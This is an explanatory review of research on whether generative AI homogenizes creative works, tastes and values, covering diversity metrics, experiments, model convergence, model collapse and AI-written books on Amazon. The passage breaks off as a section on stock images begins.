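# Does AI-Made Culture Narrow Human Tastes and Values?

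## The question and how diversity is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or video on request, after training on very large collections of existing works. It spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the new books released in 2025 were written with AI assistance. People make all this work with a fairly small number of models. If the resulting books, pictures and songs resemble one another, people may encounter a narrower range of works and, in time, come to like a narrower range. People also take some of their ideas of right and wrong from stories, so their values might become more alike too. Since AI developers train models on people's preferences, later models could learn these narrower tastes and values and reproduce them.

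For all of that to happen, six things have to be true:

1. Works made with AI resemble one another more than works made without it.
2. AI works displace human creators, so that people make fewer works of their own. Economists call this crowd-out.
3. Attention shifts to the AI works. A novel that nobody opens changes nobody's taste.
4. Tastes follow exposure: people come to like what they meet often.
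5. Values follow culture: what people read and watch alters what they think good or important.
6. Models learn the result, through training on the preferences of people whose tastes and values have already narrowed.

Any of these links can hold while the next one fails. Many near-identical songs won't change tastes if nobody listens to them, and a population might come to love the same kind of thriller without changing its mind about honesty or the death penalty. The second link is also not always necessary. If established novelists start drafting with a model, their books may grow more alike even though nobody has lost a job. It therefore matters whether a work is AI-generated, meaning that a model made all of it, or AI-assisted, meaning that a person made it with a model's help. Studies define these categories differently, so two figures for "AI works" may cover different kinds of work.

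### Tastes, values and the systems that act on them

A person's tastes are the works and styles they like, as shown by what they choose to read, watch or hear. Their values are what they consider good, right or important in morals, politics or the conduct of life. A preference is only a ranking of one option over another, such as one song or one answer over another. Preferences are what economists and AI developers can record, so they work mostly with those and infer tastes and values from them.

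The inference can go wrong because people choose from what is in front of them, and two people with different tastes may choose alike when they are shown the same few works. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) simulates this possibility. Each simulated user has a fixed favourite genre, yet some ways of recommending items pull everyone's consumption towards the same popular items. Someone who saw only the consumption records would conclude that tastes had converged. So evidence that people consume the same things bears on the third link, but the fourth needs separate evidence.

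A generative model learns statistical patterns from the works it is trained on, then makes a new work by sampling from the range of works that those patterns make probable. According to Youngblood and colleagues, when many people use the same model, each output tends to come from the most probable part of that range, so the average work may improve while the works differ less from one another.

A recommender chooses which existing works to show each user, usually from records of past behaviour. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) formally defines one version of this process. The software gives every item a relevance score for each user, shows the user the highest-scoring items (twenty in the paper's simulations), and periodically retrains on what users then chose.

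Preference-based alignment is a way of training a model to behave as people want. People, or models used in their place, compare outputs and pick the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to make outputs like the preferred ones more likely, often using a reward model that predicts these choices.

### Diversity of what, and between whom

Produced variety is how many works exist and how much they differ. Consumed diversity is how varied the works are that people read, watch or hear. Produced variety can rise without consumed diversity rising, as when a library doubles its stock but every borrower takes home the same title. Individual diversity is how varied one person's reading or listening is. Between-person diversity is how much people differ from one another, either in what they consume or in their tastes and values. Narrowing means a fall in between-person diversity of either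 kind.

Narrowing is different from lock-in, a state in which tastes, values or beliefs become hard to change. When people are split into two hostile camps that nobody leaves, their views are locked in but have not narrowed. A craze that everyone takes up in summer and drops by winter narrows tastes without locking them in.

Youngblood and colleagues blame much of the disagreement about AI and creativity on another confusion, between a single work and a set of works. Novelty is a property of one work compared with what came before, while diversity is a property of a collection. A tool can help each of a thousand writers produce a more novel story than they would have alone, yet make the thousand stories more alike.

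The economist Tyler Cowen (2002) drew a similar distinction about trade in *Creative Destruction*. He separated diversity within a society, which is the range of choices its members have, from diversity across societies, which is whether those choices differ from place to place. When one society sells a new artwork to another, the buyers have more to choose from, but the two societies become more alike. Cowen writes that trade makes societies "commonly diverse" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2012).

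Cowen adds that comparing societies as collectives can hide what happens to the people in them. For example, two towns of equal size might each have its own song, which everyone there sings. After trade, half of each town sings one song and half sings the other. The towns are now indistinguishable, but people within each town differ. The chance that two people picked at random from the combined population sing different songs is one half both before and after trade.

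Cowen distinguishes two more kinds. Diversity over time is how much culture changes from one generation to the next. Operative diversity is how much of the world's variety people can effectively enjoy. The world of 1450 was very diverse, but hardly anyone could benefit from that diversity. *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a review of the book, finds the argument half convincing because Cowen never defines cultural diversity. The complaint has some force, since Cowen describes the kinds of diversity in words, without specifying how much of one makes up for a loss of another.

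### Counting plays

Researchers who quantify diversity usually start from three components, which *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2007 framework by Andrew Stirling. Variety is the number of categories present, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. A shop with ten shelves of crime fiction and one book of poems has two categories, poor balance and a fair amount of disparity.

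The commonest measure of concentration, meaning how far attention or sales fall on a few works or creators, is the Gini coefficient. If song $i$ has $x_i$ plays, there are $n$ songs, and the average song has $\bar{x}$ plays, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The formula adds up the differences in plays between all pairs of songs and scales the total. The result is 0 when every song has the same number of plays and close to 1 when a single song in a large catalogue has them all.

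Shannon entropy starts from shares. If song $i$ has a share $p_i$ of all plays,

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is hard to picture, so many researchers report $e^H$, the effective number of songs. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) explains it as the number of equally popular songs that would give the same diversity. Four songs with equal shares count as four, while two songs with shares of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4.

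*Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) points out that entropy responds to both variety and balance, while the Gini coefficient responds only to balance. This difference is important when AI tools fill catalogues with works that find no audience. If six songs have three plays each, the Gini coefficient is 0 and the effective number is 6. If someone then uploads six more songs that nobody plays, and listening doesn't change, the effective number is still 6, but the Gini coefficient over the whole catalogue rises to 0.5.

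Neither measure takes any account of disparity, or of who is listening.

### Three listeners and six songs

Suppose three listeners choose from the same six songs, and each makes six plays. In case A, each listener plays two songs three times each, and nobody else plays those songs. In case B, each listener plays all six songs once. Every song gets three plays in both cases, so the charts alone would not show the difference.

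| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient across songs | 0 | 0 |
| Effective number of songs, all plays together | 6 | 6 |
| Effective number of songs per listener | 2 | 6 |
| Overlap between any two listeners (Jaccard index) | 0 | 1 |
| Effective number of distinct listeners | 3 | 1 |

The Jaccard index is the number of songs two listeners share divided by the number that at least one of them plays. The last row uses a decomposition that van Dam borrows from ecology, in which total diversity equals the diversity within each group multiplied by the diversity between groups. Case A is 6 = 2 × 3, because three people play two songs each and share none. Case B is 6 = 6 × 1, because all three play the same six songs. If the listeners were countries, moving from A to B would be the trade Cowen describes, in which every country has more to choose from but the choices are the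 same everywhere.

The choice of which items to include in the calculation can hide the difference between the two cases. Barlacchi and colleagues compute each user's Gini coefficient over only the items that user has consumed. By that method, a listener scores 0 in both cases, because each listener plays their own songs equally often. When all six songs are included, a listener in case A scores 0.67.

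Anwar and colleagues give every item a position on a genre scale. They define between-person diversity as the variance of users' average positions, and individual diversity as the average variance within each user's consumption. If the six songs have positions 1 to 6, and the three listeners in case A play songs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 respectively, between-person diversity is 2.67 and individual diversity is 0.25. In case B, they are 0 and 2.92. But if the listeners in case A play songs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 instead, they all have an average position of 3.5. Between-person diversity is then 0 and individual diversity is 2.92, the same as in case B, even though no two listeners share a song.

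Comparing people two at a time can also miss whether a whole group has anything in common. Van Dam gives an example for industries and occupations that carries over to music. Three listeners play three songs each, and any two of them share exactly one. All three may share the same hit, which makes seven different songs in total, or each pair may share a different song, which makes six. The Jaccard index is one fifth for every pair in both cases, although the three listeners have a song in common only in the first.

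Measures of diversity can also move in opposite directions in real data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment in which *The Washington Post* randomly gave some of 37,561 readers an AI-written answer, with links to its source articles, above the ordinary search results. With the AI answers, the whole group's consumption became less concentrated across topics (the Gini coefficient fell from 0.414 to 0.380). Individual diversity rose, with the average reader's effective number of topics increasing from 4.58 to 5.55. But between-person diversity fell, as pairs of readers became more similar in the topics they consumed.

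It is unclear how much the overlap shows, because most of the increase in shared information came from the answers on the results page, which readers may not have read. Pairs in which one reader had consumed nothing measurable also counted as zero overlap, so part of the rise comes from more readers receiving any information at all.

### How far apart two works are

None of this helps with the first link, which is about whether the works themselves are alike. For that, researchers mostly use embeddings. An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text, image or recording into a long list of numbers, a point in a space where similar works are supposed to lie close together. The usual summary is the mean pairwise distance. It is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of different works. For $N$ works, where work $a$ has the embedding $\mathbf{v}_a$ and every embedding is scaled to length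 one,

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \mathbf{v}_a \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$$

The product $\mathbf{v}_a \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$ is the cosine similarity of two works, which is 1 when their embeddings point the same way. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) uses this measure on research ideas written by ten language models.

Mean pairwise distance is the most popular embedding measure, but far from the best. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items, some simulated and some real text, in which they gradually increased variety, balance or disparity while holding the other two constant. Several measures outperformed mean pairwise distance on all three components, and graph entropy did best overall. A study that finds no change in mean pairwise distance may therefore have missed a change in diversity. It can also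 be unclear what differences an embedding distance reflects. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) acknowledges that its embedding measures cannot tell different wordings of one idea from different ideas.

A worse problem is that some encoders respond more to a text's length than to its content. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier study by Liu, which found that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum grew more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments on a sister forum changed far less. The encoder in that study rates almost all texts as similar, and longer texts as more similar still. Cutting 20,000 comments from 150 words to ten changed their average similarity by eight times the reported effect. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which destroys the content but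 keeps the lengths, 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained. Conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until 2022 and then stopped, which changed the similarity scores in a way that looked like an effect of AI. With length held constant, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically detectable.

Comparisons over time are the most exposed to this, because the length of what people post keeps changing. Randomised experiments are safer. Liu and Shu re-analysed a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some people wrote short stories with an idea from an AI model. They found that the AI-assisted stories were more alike under all three encoders they tried. But the same stories looked more diverse after a common correction for crowded embeddings, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales what remains.

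## How alike the works made with AI are

A language model writes one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability and then drawing one. If many people ask the same model for a story about a lighthouse, most of them get the kind of story it is most likely to write, so the stories may each be good but differ little. People writing alone would have started from different memories and reading instead of the same probabilities.

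*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) lists several things that make a model's outputs even more alike. Training gives common sequences of words a high probability and treats rare ones as noise. Later training on human preferences rewards answers near the middle of what raters like. Developers may also run a model at a low temperature, a setting that makes the most likely words even more likely.

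A single user is unlikely to notice the effect. In an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, which Youngblood and colleagues describe, each participant's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a tool that used no AI, but different participants' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that users check whether their work is good but rarely ask whether someone else would have got the same result, and that they have no way to find out from the software.

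### Experiments on people using AI

In the best-known early experiment, which Liu and Shu later re-analysed, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned people to write a very short story with no AI, with the option of one idea from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Evaluators rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another. According to an account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, novelty rose most among writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand.

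The effect can be much larger. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Youngblood and colleagues report that every idea from people without AI was unique, while 94 per cent of the ideas from people using ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine participants independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

That task is an extreme case. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as $d = 0.334$, meaning that the AI users' work scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on similarity. If the scores are normally distributed, a random score from the AI users would be higher than one from the other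 group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The result held up under the usual checks, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found that publication bias did not explain it.

The effect was strongest for idea generation, where people look for solutions to a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker for open-ended exercises such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip. This may be why the effect was so large in the toy experiment, since there are a limited number of sensible things to do with a brick and a fan, and people who use a model will often get the same few.

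Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports two further findings from the meta-analysis. The diversity of essays and artworks made outside the laboratory fell by a small but significant amount after AI tools became common. People who had used AI also produced more similar work on a later task. Both results come from small groups of studies. The second also fits poorly with an experiment by Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in which short-term use of generative AI had no broad influence on designers' creative thinking. Nearly all the research in the meta-analysis concerns text, so it provides little evidence about music.

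The benefit to individuals may be larger than the loss of variety. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone on creative tasks by about half a standard deviation ($g = 0.54$). But that estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.81), there were signs of publication bias, and the meta-analysis measures something different from the analysis of variety.

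### Words and ideas

How uniform AI-assisted writing looks depends partly on whether researchers examine its wording or its ideas. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, both from sentence to sentence and from applicant to applicant. Readers still rated the later essays as more creative because they responded to the varied wording, even when they considered many essays together.

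A comparison over time can't show on its own that AI caused the change, because other things about college applications may also have changed. Moon and colleagues therefore ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same pattern of more varied words and less varied ideas.

Sourati and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, that rewriting by AI made styles more alike but mostly kept the ideas. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three language models rewrite thousands of them. Rewriting reduced variation in the writing's complexity by 21 to 50 per cent, but 87 per cent of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original.

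The two results are compatible. Sourati and colleagues gave the models finished texts, which already contained someone's ideas, whereas a college applicant can ask a model what to write about. The two studies also measured different features of the wording, and a set of essays can use many different words and still be equally complex. Probably, people who only want their prose tidied lose some of their individual style, while people who ask for ideas become more alike in what they say.

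### Different models, similar answers

If this similarity came from everyone using the same model, people could avoid it by choosing different ones. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett tested this in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) by giving verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Dolan reports that the typical chatbot did as well as the average person or slightly better on most tests, but that different chatbots' answers were much more alike than different people's.

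Two simple ways of making the models' answers less alike failed. PsyPost reports that raising the temperature made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. Telling the models to be bold and creative made individual answers slightly more original but left them about as similar to one another as before.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases.

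Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When plotted in two dimensions, the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They put the same kind of request to 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers. A weaver came fourth, at 13.6 per cent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and more than thirty other comparisons were rarer still. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2 per cent for a river and 3.3 per cent for weaving.

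This correction makes the models look less varied, if anything. Many of the rare comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the results for time exaggerate how similar the answers are in general.

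Their objection to the similarity scores is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for answers to different requests, which are naturally very low, though the current version of their paper describes this comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, and this alone makes their embeddings similar. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32 per cent of these also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

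Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so the smaller experiment by Wenger and Kenett is better evidence for how models compare with people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, although Wenger and Kenett's test gave a different impression. Both findings can be right, since a better prompt could make a model's answers more varied but still less varied than people's.

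Xu and colleagues, whose work Youngblood and colleagues summarise, also found that plot elements recur far more often across stories written by language models than across stories written by people. Models do have their own recognisable habits. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports that they differ in text length, vocabulary and how often they open with a disclaimer, but people still differ from one another more than models do.

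Newer models may be more alike than older ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, comparing only models from different providers. When they asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between the models' answers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. For the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, the distance fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

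The first of these declines is large, but Patel and colleagues treated each model's whole list of uses as a single text and did not hold its length constant. Liu and Shu's work on embeddings showed how much length can distort such scores. If newer models write longer lists, that may explain some of the apparent convergence.

### What happens as more people use a model

Most experiments compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does. Real populations are somewhere between. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how diversity should change along the way. Let $x$ be the share of people who use the model. If we pick two works at random, they come from two non-users with probability $(1-x)^2$, from two users with probability $x^2$, and from one of each with probability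 $2x(1-x)$. The average difference between two works is therefore

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{HH} + 2x(1-x) D_{HA} + x^2 D_{AA}$$

where $D_{HH}$ is the average difference between two works by non-users, $D_{AA}$ the same for two users, and $D_{HA}$ the average difference between a non-user's work and a user's.

Suppose that $D_{HH}$ and $D_{HA}$ are both 0.6 and $D_{AA}$ is 0.2. Diversity falls from 0.6 to 0.5 when half the population uses the model, and then to 0.2 when everyone does. Researchers who measured diversity at the halfway point would miss most of the loss.

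Now suppose that works made with AI are similar to each other but very different from human ones, so that $D_{HA}$ is 0.8. Diversity then rises at first, because a new style adds variety while it is uncommon, even if it is uniform. Diversity reaches 0.65 when a quarter of people use the model, returns to 0.6 when half do, and ends at 0.2 as before.

To measure these quantities, Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, such as explanations for stars vanishing one by one, with 50 answers for each task under each way of working. Diversity fell fastest when users copied the model's answer. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model polished theirs. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers themselves, their hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less diverse.

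Nguyen and colleagues also tested a second change, which helped in most settings. They replaced the single model with five from different developers and told them to adopt various personas. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) reports a supporting result. Participants who saw some of 300 story plots generated with ten personas wrote stories as diverse as those of people without AI. In both studies, the diversity of what users received mattered more than the fact that it came from software. However, Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing works from separate groups. People who choose their own tools might mostly pick the same popular chatbot and accept its first answer.

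### Where people fit in

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into planning, drafting, reviewing and revising, with two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate instance of GPT-4 Turbo carried out each stage and passed the result on. The experiment produced 427 story versions. Those from all-human chains had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for all-AI chains. Readers preferred the AI stories, rating their creativity 5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the human stories.

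The difference in diversity seems to come from how people and models revise. People often removed parts of the plot or changed the role those parts played, while the models mostly reworded and elaborated. For instance, two separate AI chains both produced a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter, and later revisions kept that plot.

Li and colleagues next put people in one role and left everything else to the model. The table gives the diversity of the final stories.

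| Human role in an AI chain | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Drafting | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

People who reviewed the story made little difference because the model that revised it used little of their advice. People who wrote the draft added variety, but later AI revisions removed much of it. People who did the final revision added the most variety because no later step changed their work, although their stories tended to get lower creativity ratings. Having people plan the story gave the best balance of variety and creativity, with ratings close to those of the all-AI stories. All four arrangements still produced less diverse stories than the all-human chains. GPT-4 Turbo was an old model by 2026, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer ones.

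An experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2026) gives a more hopeful result. Over several generations, each participant in a network chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. As Youngblood and colleagues describe it, AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories, but these grew more alike. Mixed networks of people and AI started with less diversity but ended up with more than the AI-only networks. The models kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and storylines, so the mixed groups could both produce new material and retain it.

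Oddly, the AI stories began as the most diverse in this experiment but were the least diverse throughout Li and colleagues' experiment. The designs differ in how stories pass between participants, so neither ranking is likely to be a fixed property of models. In each experiment, variety depended on how people and models were combined, which a comparison of people with AI and people without it can't show.

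AI can also introduce things that people would rarely find on their own. In an experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, also described by Youngblood and colleagues, only one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When the researchers included three AI agents that used this strategy among the first generation of players, it spread and then lasted through four generations made up only of people.

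### When output becomes input

Works made with AI become material for later works, so small losses of variety might build up. Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau tested a simple version of this. One AI system made a picture, another described it, the first made a new picture from the description, and so on. According to Naked Capitalism's *AI-Induced Cultural Stagnation Is No Longer Speculation* (2026), the pictures converged on a set of bland stock images, even though nobody retrained either system. A likely reason is that a description leaves out most of what is in a picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with whatever is typical.

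The experiment shows what the systems do when no one steps in to reject a dull picture or keep a strange one, and few people use AI this way.

Retraining adds a second problem, which researchers call model collapse. When developers train each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, the rarest kinds of output disappear first. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this as losing the tails of the distribution.

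Songs can lose variety when each model learns from the previous model's output, even if no model is biased towards popular styles. Suppose a model learns from 100 songs and reproduces each style in proportion to its share of those songs. It writes 100 new songs, and the next model learns only from those. If a style had one song in the original hundred, the chance that none of the new songs uses it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, and once a style is lost it can't return. The chance that two random songs differ in style falls by an average of 1 per cent per generation, so after 100 generations it is about 37 per cent of its original value. A model that favours the most probable output would lose variety faster.

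Keeping some human work in the training data can preserve most of the diversity. Suppose each training song has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the original human collection. Lost styles can then come back, and in this example diversity settles at about 95 per cent of its original level instead of drifting towards zero. Ghafouri similarly describes experiments in which variance drops rapidly once synthetic data dominates the training set. Collapse is therefore a danger mainly when developers replace human data with AI output, rather than add AI output to it. But the calculation assumes that the human songs stay as varied as they were. If people start writing songs like the model's, fresh human data would restore less of the lost diversity.

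People's choices can also reduce variety. On the website Artbreeder, users remix one another's AI-generated images by altering and combining them. In a study of 130,882 chains of remixes, reported by Youngblood and colleagues, users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, although more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The chains drifted towards a few recurring themes. The image generator made some pictures easier to produce than others, but users chose which to develop, so a more varied generator would have prevented only part of the drift.

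### Four centuries of Go

Convergence may also begin before AI arrives. Players of the board game Go have recorded their games for about four hundred years. After the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, many people expected the standard opening moves to disappear. Professionals did depart from known sequences earlier and more often at first. But when Beheim (2025), whose work Youngblood and colleagues discuss, compared this change with the whole record, the disruption looked modest and short-lived.

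The variety of openings had begun to decline decades earlier. It peaked in the early 1980s, then fell as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. Openings were most diverse when the population of players was neither very small nor very large. A plausible explanation is that a very small population has few people to invent openings, while in a large, well-connected one everybody soon learns the same good moves.

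Some openings in Go are better than others, which gives players more reason to copy one another than novelists have. But novelists also read one another, and their communities are much larger and better connected than they were fifty years ago. A comparison of novels from just before and just after 2022 could therefore mistake an older trend toward similarity for an effect of AI.

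## What happens to human creators when AI works enter the market

Even if works made with AI are very similar, the total variety of works need not fall as long as people keep making as many of their own. Whether they do depends on how much income and attention they can still get once AI has made new works cheap.

### Why cheap entry can help readers

People write books when they expect the benefit, in income and enjoyment, to outweigh the time and effort. Language models reduce the effort, so more people publish and some authors publish more often. Readers can gain from this because nobody can reliably predict which books they will like. Each extra book is another chance to produce one they do, and many bestsellers started out self-published.

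Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, express the benefit with a standard economic model of choice. Each book $j$ has a quality $\delta_j$, which means whatever makes people want to buy it, and has nothing to do with literary merit. The consumer surplus, or the benefit an average reader gets from being able to choose among all the books, is proportional to

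$$\ln\left(1 + \sum_{j} e^{\delta_j}\right)$$

The 1 stands for the option of reading none of the books. The exponential gives a popular book far more weight than an unpopular one, and the logarithm makes each extra book add less when there are already many good ones.

Suppose that the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the distribution of their quality stays the same. The 100th-best book is then at the 95th percentile instead of the 90th, so it is better than before. If quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the quality of the 100th-best book rises from about 1.28 to 1.64. The surplus rises by about 9 per cent.

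If entry doubles but average quality falls by 0.5, the 100th-best book has a quality of about 1.14. That is lower than before, so someone who reads only the top hundred is worse off. The surplus still rises by about 3 per cent, because there are more books in the middle of the range. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate falling quality with a fivefold increase in entry. In that case, even the 100th-best book improves, to about 1.55.

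In this model, adding a book can never make readers worse off, however bad the book is, because they find what they want without effort. The model also assumes that their tastes don't change. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses a model in which searching takes effort. In that model, a large number of new works can make good ones so hard to find that people buy less and the market shrinks.

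### Books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel counted the English-language ebooks released on Amazon each month. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 between 2020 and mid-2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

They then ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged almost no books released before 2023, but about 30 per cent of those released during 2023 and more than 60 per cent by late 2025. The number of releases without AI text has stayed about the same, so books with it account for nearly all the growth.

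People read the AI books much less. They averaged 5.9 reader ratings, compared with 81.9 for the other books, though the AI books were also newer. When Reimers and Waldfogel adjusted for age and compared books from the same category and month, the AI books had about 61 per cent fewer ratings.

Most of this gap reflects who uses AI. Authors whose earlier books had done poorly and people who had never published were more likely to adopt it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35 to 40 per cent as large. It also narrowed between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to better models, since authors' experience with AI explained little of the change.

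In categories where releases grew faster, new books ranked below each month's 200 most-read were better than similarly ranked books in other categories, but the top 200 were no better. This resembles the example above, in which the gains come from the middle.

Reimers and Waldfogel became less optimistic about how much AI books benefit readers as they revised their paper. In the first version, from January 2026, they wrote that language models could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. For the May version, they compared all the books released in a year with only those that had no detected AI text. The AI books raised the surplus by 0.4 per cent in 2023, 3.3 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure could be anywhere from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent, depending on how readily readers switch between books. In the latest version, retitled *AI and the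 Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The yearly figures don't directly contradict the first estimate, because they measure the effect in single years and the first estimate was a long-run projection.

Reimers and Waldfogel collected every book in eight narrow categories, such as women sleuths and alternative history, to find out whether AI had pushed authors out of the market. They tracked authors who first published between 2010 and 2022, adjusting for the usual decline in output over a career. These authors' output was stable until mid-2023 and then rose. According to the latest version of the paper, they kept producing books without AI at the same rate, so the increase came from books in which they used AI.

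### Steady output, falling income?

Authors can publish as much as ever and earn less from it. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues tracked the sales of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector, and counted a book as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. None of the books included a disclosure about whether they contained AI text.

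Books with substantial AI text made up 20 per cent of the sample but only 12 per cent of sales in the months around their release. Their share of all sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. Some sold very well, and one earned \$643,000 in a year, but much of the business depends on volume. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per novel.

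Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books with no AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres, measured by revenue per book up to 90 days after release. In the eighth, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, revenue per book rose by 35 per cent. AI text reached that genre last and was least common there, which is what one would expect if AI books were taking sales from books without AI text.

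But the evidence that AI caused the fall is weak. Revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, before it fell in 2025. Fantasy may also simply have become more popular. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold and revenue only ninefold, but their sample contains no books from before 2023, so both increases are measured from almost nothing. They describe their comparisons as associational.

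They also found that human-written books had a smaller lead in genres where more titles are available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. A subscriber pays nothing extra to try an unfamiliar book, so an AI novel only has to be worth the time it takes to read.

The bestselling AI books don't seem to contain much new language. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five existing books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the internet. Such phrases covered about 42 per cent of the text in the bestselling AI books, 37 per cent in bestselling self-published books without AI text, and 19 per cent in novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. This suggests that human authors of bestselling genre fiction were already reusing a common stock of phrases, and that AI added to the habit. The measure can't show that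 any book was copied from another.

### Stock images

Goldberg and Lam studied a website that sells stock images. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it still banned those that contained brand names. Goldberg and Lam treated each keyword as a separate market and compared the markets where AI images were allowed with those where they were not.

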